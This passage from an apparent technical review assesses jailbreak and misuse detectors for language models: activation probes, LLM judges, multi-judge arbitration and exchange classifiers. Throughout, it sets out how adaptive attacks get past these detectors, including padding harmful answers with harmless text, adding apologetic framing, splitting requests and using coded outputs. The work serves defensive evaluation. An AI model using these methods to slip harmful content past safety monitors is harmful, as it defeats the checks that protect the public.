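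The toxic signal fell below its threshold in almost every finished prompt, while the jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold in all of them. JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals are above their thresholds, so it missed almost all of these attacks. A rule that flagged a prompt on either signal would have caught them, but it would also flag more harmless prompts. Attackers would also start trying to lower both signals, which this experiment didn't test.

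Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples didn't fix the weakness, and the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% across five calibrations. JBShield also has a component that adjusts the guarded model's activations to steer it back towards refusing. With this component, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time in the original set of configurations.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between the guarded model's average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations line up with this direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual the numbers are:

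d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for a group of known prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together within that group. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if prompts in the group rarely vary in that way. RTV calculates one distance to the harmless prompts and another to the plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt if both exceed the same threshold. It leaves plain harmful requests for the guarded model to refuse.

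At a 5% false-positive rate, RTV caught all 164 attack prompts that Derya and Sunar had built against JBShield, but at 1% it caught 81%. Even 1% is far above the 0.05% of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' detectors flag, so the 100% detection rate is weak evidence of how RTV would perform at the thresholds a large provider would use.

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV, again with full knowledge of the detector. Their better attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that suppressing the model's refusals disturbs the same measurements that must stay normal to avoid detection. The argument is plausible, and the attacks usually overcame the model's refusals but failed to get past the detector. But with only 100 requests, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 14%, and all the tests used one model.

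A less technical attack may do better. RTV caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a request in natural prose, although PAIR doesn't target RTV. If more than a sixth of such attempts produced harmful answers, and RTV missed those at the same rate, the attack success rate would exceed 7%. Derya and Sunar acknowledge the weakness and suggest also analysing the prompt's meaning, as a guard model does.

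### Ranks instead of distances

Zhang and colleagues tested four other detectors that read the guarded model's internal state: HiddenDetect, SaP, GradSafe and HSF. HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction associated with refusal, SaP checks whether activations stay inside a region it has learned to treat as safe, and GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. For each detector, the researchers built an adaptive attack meant to get a harmful answer and pass the detector at the same time. The table shows the results for these four and the researchers' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), on Llama 2 7B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate.

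| Detector | Caught, ordinary attack | Caught, adaptive attack | Attack success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

The last column gives what Zhang and colleagues call the "evasion attack success rate". Their "attack success rate" counts every attempt that gets a harmful answer, whether or not the detector catches it. On a second model, Vicuna 7B, the four earlier detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks, and MTK caught 85%.

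The attackers in these tests, like those in Derya and Sunar's, had the guarded model's parameters and would probably do worse without them.

MTK compares each new prompt with a reference collection of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At every layer of the guarded model, it sorts the collection by distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank. Harmless prompts usually stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in the deeper layers. A standard anomaly detector, trained on the rankings recorded for harmless prompts, flags any prompt whose rankings across the layers look unusual.

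Because MTK uses ranks, an attacker can't directly calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect its score. Zhang and colleagues tried three approximations, and none produced an attack success rate above 19%. They attribute this to the way MTK tracks a prompt's neighbours, but the approximations may instead have been poor. Using ranks hinders gradient-based attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' automated search doesn't need gradients, and Zhang and colleagues don't report testing MTK against an adaptive attack of that kind.

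Overlap between the reference and test data may also have helped MTK. The AdvBench benchmark supplied some of the harmful reference prompts as well as the requests behind the test attacks, although Zhang and colleagues say that the reference and test prompts came from different datasets. OR-Bench, another benchmark, supplied alarming but harmless prompts for both, which makes MTK's 2% false-positive rate on such prompts less impressive. MTK's average AUROC on Llama 2 7B was 0.88 with other combinations of reference data, compared with about 0.94 with the standard collection. Its performance therefore doesn't depend entirely on the overlap, although its best results may depend on it.

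The teams that built RTV and MTK produced the adaptive results for them. Developers also produced the favourable results for most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The adaptive attacks on RTV and MTK were all automated, and neither team reports a trial with human red-teamers.

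## General language models used as judges

A general language model can check text for misuse without being trained to do so. The operator explains in a prompt, in ordinary language, what counts as misuse, and the model applies that explanation to the text it receives. Because an LLM judge doesn't depend on a collection of known attacks, it may recognise a harmful request in a form that a guard model's developers didn't think to include. But it may also follow instructions that an attacker has written into the text it is checking.

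### From a written policy to a verdict

A zero-shot judge needs only a policy and a text. A program puts both into one prompt, asks whether the text breaks the policy, and reads the verdict from the model's reply. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

R = P(X, C),

where P is the model, X is the text under review, C is the rest of the prompt and R is the verdict. Developers improve a guard model by retraining it, which changes P. The operator of a judge changes only C. A provider that wants to cover a new kind of misuse can add a paragraph to the policy and apply it to the next request, without collecting labelled examples first.

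For a few-shot judge, C also contains worked examples, each a text with its correct verdict. The model picks up the pattern from these examples without any change to its parameters. Examples help when the difference between misuse and acceptable use is easier to show than to describe, but they make every check longer. Examples alone don't make a judge robust. Attack success against one pipeline of few-shot judges rose from 0% to 71% when researchers built an attack for it.

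The model assigns each possible verdict a probability that depends on both X and C, and in the simplest case it returns the most probable one. An operator who can read these probabilities can set a threshold, as with a guard model. If only the verdict is visible, the operator has to adjust the wording instead and remeasure the false-positive rate after each change.

### The BELLS benchmark

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared zero-shot judges with specialised products on a benchmark called BELLS. The benchmark contains 990 direct prompts in eleven categories of harm, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of such prompts. Some jailbreaks disguise the characters of the text, some wrap the request in a story or role-play, and some come from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the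 request.

The researchers gave six general models one short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. They ran five products on the same prompts: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard.

| System | Direct harmful prompts caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
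| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
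| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The published table labels the two detection columns the other way round, but the paper's category breakdown and discussion of the results fit the order used here.

In the BELLS score, each of the two detection rates counts for a quarter, and the share of benign prompts left unflagged counts for half. A detector that flagged nothing would score 0.5, as would one that flagged everything, so LLM Guard's 0.700 is weaker than it looks.

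All six general models outscored all five products, but the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. NeMo is also a product only in a loose sense, because it gave a longer prompt to GPT-3.5, an older general model. The top seven scorers were therefore all LLM judges.

All six general models caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a category with about 30 prompts. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of them. Llama Guard 4, which Mariaccia and colleagues tested only on direct prompts, caught 70%.

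Two of the products compared, Prompt Guard and LLM Guard, are designed mainly to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not plainly worded harmful questions. A companion post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, defends the comparison because a misuse filter in real use must handle both kinds of input. It also reports that some products flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Those products had learned to recognise the template, which an attacker can change while keeping the same request.

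Mariaccia and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance. PAIR refines its prompts through repeated queries, but every detector received the same finished set, and nobody revised a prompt after a detector caught it. The test was therefore non-adaptive by Aremu and colleagues' definition. It shows that general models recognise a wider range of known attacks, but not how long they would withstand an attacker who kept adapting to them. The results hint that general models may not hold up well, since they did well on stories and role-play but struggled with the PAIR prompts, which are closest to what a patient attacker would produce. The companion post also cautions that accurate monitoring isn't the same as robust monitoring.

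The false-positive rates are also too high for checking every request on a large service. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a judge with GPT-4's results would catch 87 of them but also wrongly flag about 15,000 harmless requests. The test had only about 330 benign prompts, too few to confirm a rate low enough for that use. BELLS also covers only single prompts and leaves out the guarded model's answers.

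Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted against its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large on more than half, either by answering a prompt classified as harmful or by refusing one classified as benign. A separate check can therefore be useful even when it runs on the same model, because the provider can ask for a classification first and act on it. A vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but the test had only 100 prompts, so the gain was at most four prompts.

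According to the companion post, the team excluded the Llama models it tried as judges because they failed to answer the classification question more than half the time. An operator has to decide how to handle an exchange when the judge returns no usable verdict. Letting it through would give attackers a reason to write text that the judge won't classify.

Specialised detectors have since partly caught up with general models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. The best specialised detectors matched the best general models at recognising plainly harmful prompts and answers, with both catching 93% to 96% at similarly low false-positive rates. The specialised detectors were typically about five times faster. General models had a higher median detection rate for jailbreaks on three of four datasets,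 but the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two dedicated products performed best on prompt injection.

Waibl and colleagues found that more capable models within a family didn't reliably catch more misuse, although newer or larger ones produced fewer false positives. This is evidence against reading the earlier result to mean that misuse detection improves automatically as general models do. The newer benchmark also provides less evidence about adaptive attackers, because it excludes prompts that an automatic search had optimised against a particular model. Its developers wanted to test detectors on jailbreaks that aren't tied to one target.

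### Why a judge can be swayed

A judge receives the operator's instructions and the text under review in the same sequence of words. The operator can label the two parts, but the labels are also text, and the model gives some words more authority than others only because it learned to. The writer of the text under review can therefore include words that the model treats as part of its task. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that safety guards can also be led to grade a harmless text instead of the one they were supposed to check.

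Guard models have the same problem in principle, since they too read the policy and the text together. But they are trained to do little except classify, which seems to protect them from the crudest attempts. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, added a plain request for a safe verdict to harmful outputs. For four models fine-tuned for safety, this increased the share of outputs missed by no more than 2 percentage points, but the same request worked on a general-purpose evaluation model with 8 billion parameters. A general model can apply a new policy without training because it follows instructions, so it is hard to remove this weakness and keep the benefit.

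A judge can also respond to an answer's tone instead of its content. Language models usually apologize when they refuse unsafe requests, so in the text they learn from, an apology tends to accompany a safe answer. A judge that has learned this pattern may treat an apology as evidence of safety even when harmful material follows. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* by adding the same apologetic text to every answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that in this test an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

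Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose their other additions by the same reasoning. They tested citations because safe answers to questions about disputed facts often cite sources, and offers to help with something else because refusals often end with one. They also tested the answer's length and its position in the prompt. Judges have learned from text in which these features accompany safe answers, but an attacker can add them to an unsafe one. The 98% is the largest shift they measured, and it applies to comparisons in which a judge picks the safer answer. A detector that must label a single answer safe or unsafe may be less affected.

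The wording of the judge's prompt also matters, in ways an operator could not guess. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested three widely used prompt templates on four small open models, asking each model to choose the better of two translations. Under one attack, Llama 3.1 8B never chose the worse translation with the Arena-Hard template, but chose it 73% of the time with Google's. Averaged over three attacks, the two templates differed by 42 percentage points. Mistral 7B showed nearly the opposite pattern. With Arena-Hard, the attack that never worked on Llama succeeded against Mistral 96% of the time.

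Li and colleagues then looked for a better template by changing one component at a time, such as the list of criteria or a requirement that the judge write its own answer first. The resulting template reduced attack success against Mistral from 96% to 14%. They describe it as consistently better than the existing templates, but with OpenChat 3.5, the model they had used in the search, average attack success was 6%, compared with 2% for Arena-Hard. An operator therefore has to test a template together with the model that will run it, and test again after changing either.

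### Changing the output without changing the harm

Eiras and colleagues measured how much a detector's verdict depends on features other than harm. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, in another style. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the harmful answers were still harmful. In a separate test, they left the harmful text unchanged and added other material to it.

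The four detectors are guard models, although the paper calls them judges. The table gives their evasion rates, and its last column shows the most damaging of three kinds of added material for each detector.

| Detector | Unchanged | Retold as a story | Most damaging addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 28% |
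| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the best of the four on unchanged answers, but it was the worst once the researchers surrounded the harmful material with harmless text, classifying all 100 answers as safe. HarmBench's classifier did better, perhaps because its developers had tested it for robustness, but it missed 94% when enough harmless text was added. An overall verdict on a long answer seems to depend partly on how much of the answer is harmful, but a reader who wants the harmful part can ignore the rest.

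The detectors missed this many harmful answers even with false-positive rates of 10% to 22% on the unchanged answers, far more than a provider could accept. With 50 harmful answers, each one changes a rate by 2 percentage points. The smaller differences in the table therefore mean little, but the jump from 2% to 100% is well beyond chance.

None of the changes used a detector's responses. An attacker with a copy of the detector could try all three additions and keep the best, which is enough to produce the results in the last column. But the guarded model writes the output, so the attacker has to get it to produce the harmful answer and the surrounding material together. Eiras and colleagues consider this very likely to work on at least some models but didn't test it. This difficulty doesn't arise for a judge that checks prompts, because the attacker writes the prompt.

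### Quality scores and safety verdicts

Much of the research on attacking judges concerns judges of quality rather than safety. Developers use these judges to grade translations, code and answers to questions, and an attacker tries to get a good mark for bad work. The largest such study discussed here is by Li and colleagues, whose testing framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models on eight tasks, including translation, summarising and mathematics.

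Their main measure of success compares two changes. Write Δs for the change in the judge's score, which runs from 1 to 10, and Δq for the change in the answer's real quality, which an automatic measure puts between 0 and 1. An attack succeeds if

0.1 × Δs − Δq > 0.

If the score rises from 3 to 4 and the quality stays the same, the left side is 0.1 and the attack counts as a success. The attack also succeeds if the score doesn't change but the added text makes the answer measurably worse. By this standard, the strongest attack succeeded 95% of the time on translations. When the judge had to choose between a good translation and a bad one, the same attack made it choose the bad one 51% of the time.

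Neither the 95% nor the 51% is an evasion rate. To evade a misuse detector, an attacker must change the verdict from unsafe to safe, so a small improvement in a score does not help if the text stays on the wrong side of the threshold. Attacks on GPT-5, for example, succeeded 83% of the time by the formula above, but they usually changed its scores only slightly. The 95% would therefore be a poor predictor of how often a harmful text passes a safety judge. The 51% is closer to an evasion rate because it measures changed decisions, but choosing the better of two translations is a different task from recognising instructions for a weapon.

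Researchers sometimes confuse the two kinds of result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* credits the RobustJudge study with showing that judges can misclassify 100% of harmful outputs as safe. None of the eight tasks in that study involves harmful outputs, and the figure matches the one Eiras and colleagues reported for WildGuard.

The mechanism does carry over. Both kinds of judge read their instructions and the text together, and both respond to features that usually accompany the right answer. Li and colleagues also found judges easier to manipulate on summaries and code descriptions, where quality is partly a matter of opinion, than on mathematics and logic. Safety policies contain both fairly definite questions, such as whether a text explains how to make a particular toxin, and questions that call for an opinion, such as whether it gives an attacker meaningful help.

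Adaptive attacks on quality judges often succeed even against larger models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searched for effective wording succeeded 74% of the time against a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 72% against one with 27 billion. Success rates were lower against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, at 25% to 46%. Attacks built on one open model worked on another 51% to 63% of the time, so keeping the choice of judge secret would only partly protect a provider. Against the smallest model, a blunt instruction to output a score succeeded slightly more often than the search.

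Li and colleagues also tested a commercial judge, Alibaba's PAI-Judge, without knowing how it worked. Ready-made attacks barely changed its scores, and a search guided by those scores didn't reliably change them either. But when the researchers added irrelevant text to a flawed answer, its overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, and from about 1 to 8 on a second version of the service. This was a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

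### What the defence results leave unknown

Without a defence, attacks in the RobustJudge translation test succeeded about 60% of the time. The most effective defence split the input's words into different pieces before the judge processed them. This cut attack success to 17% but left the judge with only 30% of its normal performance. The best compromise was a second language model that checked for manipulated inputs, which reduced attack success to 27% but wrongly flagged about 33% of harmless inputs.

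Li and colleagues state that they didn't test an attacker who knows which defence is in place and builds the attack to get past it. Eight of their attacks were fixed texts. Some of the other seven adapted to the judge's responses, but not to the defence in front of the judge.

The reported success rates are therefore best read as lower limits. The second language model is also an LLM judge, and it reads the attacker's text through the same kind of channel as the first. Someone who knows it is there can try to write one text that passes both. A provider would want to know how much harder that is than passing one, but can't learn it from this study. The ranking of the defences could also change, because a filter that looks for unusual wording may stop clumsy attacks and do nothing against fluent ones. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on other defences show how much success rates can rise when attackers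 adapt.

The gap matters less for the study's negative findings, because a defence that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it will not do better against one who does.

### Separated data, reasoning and several judges

Attacks can succeed even when the prompt clearly marks where the instructions end and the text begins, which is the obvious remedy for a shared channel. Li and colleagues tried special delimiters, repeating the instructions after the text, and explicitly warning the judge. Attacks still succeeded 61% to 64% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. A structured format with reserved markers, adapted from a defence called StruQ, left the success rate at 60%. StruQ's original version also trains the model to respect the markers, which should matter more than the markers themselves, but Nasr and colleagues broke that version too.

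Reasoning before the verdict doesn't make a judge much more resistant to attack. In the RobustJudge tests, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, compared with about 76% on average for ordinary open models. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had no consistent advantage. A reasoning judge still starts from the attacker's text and can produce a longer justification for the wrong verdict.

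Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, obtained better results by dividing the work among three copies of a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, each with different instructions. All three see both the prompt and the answer. One copy assesses what the user is trying to do, and another assesses how harmful the answer is. They write their assessments independently, then each reads the other's and may revise its own. The third copy reads the whole discussion and decides whether the user gets the answer.

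The researchers assumed an attacker who knows this structure but not the exact instructions. They used a different model, GPT-5 Mini, to rewrite harmful requests so they appeared to have a legitimate purpose, which exploits the allowances the system tries to make for honest users. This produced 8,413 prompts from 18 datasets. The table compares the full system with simpler arrangements of the same model. The false-positive rates in the table come from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so they would be lower on ordinary traffic.

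| Arrangement | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 24.6% | 13.7% |
| One judge that reasons first | 21.9% | 11.6% |
| Two analysts, block if both object | 24.1% | 4.2% |
| Two analysts, block if either objects | 9.6% | 22.1% |
| Majority vote | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| Full system, one round | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Full system, two rounds | 7.3% | 6.2% |

The simple rules trade one kind of error for the other, much as changing a threshold does. The full system reduced both kinds of error compared with a single judge. A second attack targeted the final decision by adding claims that the request was justified. It raised the attack success rate against the full system to only 8.9%, compared with 24.1% for a single judge that reasons first.

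These attacks are adaptive in the broad 2018 sense but not by Aremu and colleagues' definition, because Thota and colleagues rewrote each request without using the system's verdicts. They checked only that the new version kept its harmful purpose. The 7.3% is therefore the success rate of a single informed attempt. If attempts were independent and being blocked had no consequences, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 92% against the single reasoning judge.

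The absolute figures also need some caution. The paper reports a 4.1% attack success rate against the full system on ordinary, unadapted prompts, but elsewhere reports a 91.8% detection rate, which would mean the system missed 8.2% of unsafe examples. The comparison between arrangements is more trustworthy than either number because all of them used the same underlying model and prompts.

Gemini 3 Flash fills all three roles, so if it doesn't recognise some kind of harm, neither analyst will report it and the third copy will have nothing to settle. The researchers repeated their standard tests with three other models, each filling all three roles, and got similar results. They didn't test a system that combines different models, which might give an attacker fewer shared mistakes to exploit.

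The full system takes 2.8 seconds and about 1,740 tokens per exchange, roughly twice as much as a single judge that reasons first. Thota and colleagues recommend it as a second check for uncertain or high-risk exchanges. An attacker could then avoid the second check by writing a request that doesn't appear uncertain or high-risk.

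## Outputs that look harmless without their context

A detector that reads only the prompt or only the output lacks the context the other provides. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, used one detector of each kind. Attackers got harmful answers past the pair, so Anthropic tried an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the output.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

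Sharma and colleagues trained both detectors on examples written by language models. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe harmful and harmless content. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers to match the rules, and the researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers could edit the rules and generate a new training set. The detectors generally improved with larger models, more data and more kinds of variation.

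The output detector has to judge an answer before the guarded model finishes writing it. For an answer of T tokens, training minimised

loss = λ × N + Σ Lₜ,

where the sum runs over every token t from 1 to T. Lₜ is the −ln(p) penalty described earlier for guard models, applied here to the detector's estimate, after token t, of whether the complete answer is harmful. N is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next word badly, which steadies the training, and λ sets its weight. As training went on, the developers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far, because a system that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back. On 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the two detectors blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would already have received harmful material before the output detector stopped the answer.

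Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 participated actively. They knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports after an estimated 4,700 hours of work. No reported strategy got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, though nine got answers to more than six. But this version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to use. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but these participants never attacked it.

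Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. The 2025 paper reports none, so the two accounts may cover different programs or versions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With refusal training alone, the attack success rate was about 14%. Adding the input detector reduced it to 2%, and then adding the output detector reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time, because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the detectors.

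### What evasion costs the attacker

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split harmful content into parts that each looked harmless. They could also get the guarded model to write answers that made sense only when read with the prompt.

These techniques give the guarded model extra work, which can make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect with two attacks that split the request and obscured the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Neither attack produced answers that depended on the prompt for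 their meaning, so that technique's effect on answer quality remains unmeasured.

The difference between the two scores matters because an attacker can choose the attack that does less damage to the model's answers. A gap of 17 percentage points between two similar attacks suggests that the damage depends on the particular disguise, and that an attacker who keeps looking may find one that does less. A provider could count this damage as a second layer of protection only if every way past the detectors ruined the answers.

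Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

Because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers back. They measured the "jailbreak tax", which is the drop in accuracy from the model's level before it was trained or instructed to refuse to its level on the questions it answers under the jailbreak, as a percentage of the original level. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that overcame refusals about equally well cut it by up to 92%. The tax was no smaller for larger Llama 3.1 models than for smaller ones. The same calculation gives taxes of 56% and 34% for the two attacks on Opus 4.

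More recent models seem to lose less of their capability to jailbreaks as they become more capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them made by experienced red-teamers. On five sets of science questions, mainly in biology, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. On four of the five sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few percentage points of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when Opus 4.5 was not jailbroken. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised text that weaker ones can't.

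The 7.7% applies to Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. A determined attacker might do the same, but choosing it on the test questions themselves makes the loss look slightly smaller than it is.

The loss also depends on the task. Averaged across the models, jailbreaks lowered performance by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but only 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave an agentic task, which requires taking actions, to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A selection of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. All five question sets were multiple choice, so they may understate the loss for someone who needs a long procedure with every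 step correct. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. The advice is sound because an average over 28 jailbreaks includes many that a competent attacker would discard.

### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier first reads only the prompt, as an input detector does, and can block it. If the prompt passes, the guarded model starts to answer and the classifier receives the new tokens in batches. After each batch, it estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful from the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

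The classifier stores its computations for the text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole exchange after every batch. Each batch takes little more compute than the new tokens alone require.

Cunningham and colleagues found that an ordinary input detector, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges, so they didn't need to develop new training methods. The system cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair of detectors, in which the output detector was a smaller model. A later version with several stages is much cheaper to run.

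*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) had already proposed a classifier that reads the full transcript. The paper studied only bomb-making and described the broader problem as open.

Reading both sides of a conversation helps a detector because the guarded model also has to understand the request. If a user has split harmful content into parts, the model usually has to join them to give a useful answer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the joined material was often easier to recognise. They expected reading both sides to make coded answers easier to recognise too. The model can use an unfamiliar code only if something in the conversation explains it, and the detector can read the same explanation. The detector may still lack the guarded model's ability to apply that explanation, and it can't connect requests that a user makes in separate conversations.

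### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack both designs. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an automated grader awarded points for the information in each answer. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if, on more than five questions, its answers earned at least half the points that a model without safeguards earned.

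| | Separate detectors | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

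The paper describes this as 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per query, although its own rates give 2.1. With only 15 vulnerabilities in total, chance could easily have produced the difference. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up against the exchange classifier, and the expected number would have been 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

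0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

A result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if it were no better than the older system. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth of the older system's rate to about twice the older system's rate. The researchers would need about 70 vulnerabilities to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate at the 5% significance level. At the rates they observed, that would take roughly 5 million queries, split equally between the systems.

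This calculation treats the queries as independent, but they were not. A red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and someone who has found one vulnerability probably has a better chance of finding another. The results therefore depend on far fewer separate efforts than there were queries, which makes the evidence even weaker.

How Cunningham and colleagues counted queries could also distort the rates. They left out users whose queries the detectors refused 5% of the time or less, to exclude people who had joined the program for free access to the model. But this would also exclude attackers who rarely triggered the detectors.

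Attacks that answered all eight questions turned up about once in 174,000 queries against the separate detectors and once in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a small difference. The discovery times differ more. If both systems were equally hard to break and discovery times followed an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, one time would be at least this much longer than the average of four others about 7% of the time. This weakly suggests that the systems differed in difficulty, but the 100 hours is one participant's own estimate.

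The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check outputs than the earlier system did, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger detectors are more robust. Some or all of any improvement could therefore come from the larger model rather than from the difference in context. A better comparison would have used the same model size for both designs.

The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because a system's robustness depends largely on its detectors. It could still have affected the result in either direction, because Opus 4 may refuse more attacks by itself but may also give more detailed answers to the attacks that work.

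The exchange classifier didn't achieve its result by refusing more requests. The researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and in its first week of deployment, the exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the separate detectors had in theirs. The strongest reason to prefer it is that it has all the information the separate detectors had and can relate the prompt to the response. The red-teaming results are consistent with a substantial benefit but don't establish one.

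Zhu and colleagues later tested how often different jailbreaks evaded the exchange classifier that Anthropic had deployed. Most almost never evaded it, including many that badly damaged the model's answers. Some complex ciphers succeeded 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's capability by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that adapts to the detector's responses, was the only one to avoid this tradeoff. It succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on the three models tested and reduced capability by less than 5%.

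Their "evasion rate" is the share of jailbroken queries that the classifier didn't block, whether or not the answer was harmful. It also comes from only 25 prompts per model, so 92% means 23 of 25, and the true rate could be as low as about 74%. Even so, the exchange classifier did much worse than the human red-teaming suggested. Versions of the attack that scored as less suspicious did not reduce the model's accuracy more, so the attacker didn't have to sacrifice answer quality to evade detection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the attack influences the detector without changing the question, so the guarded model can still answer normally.

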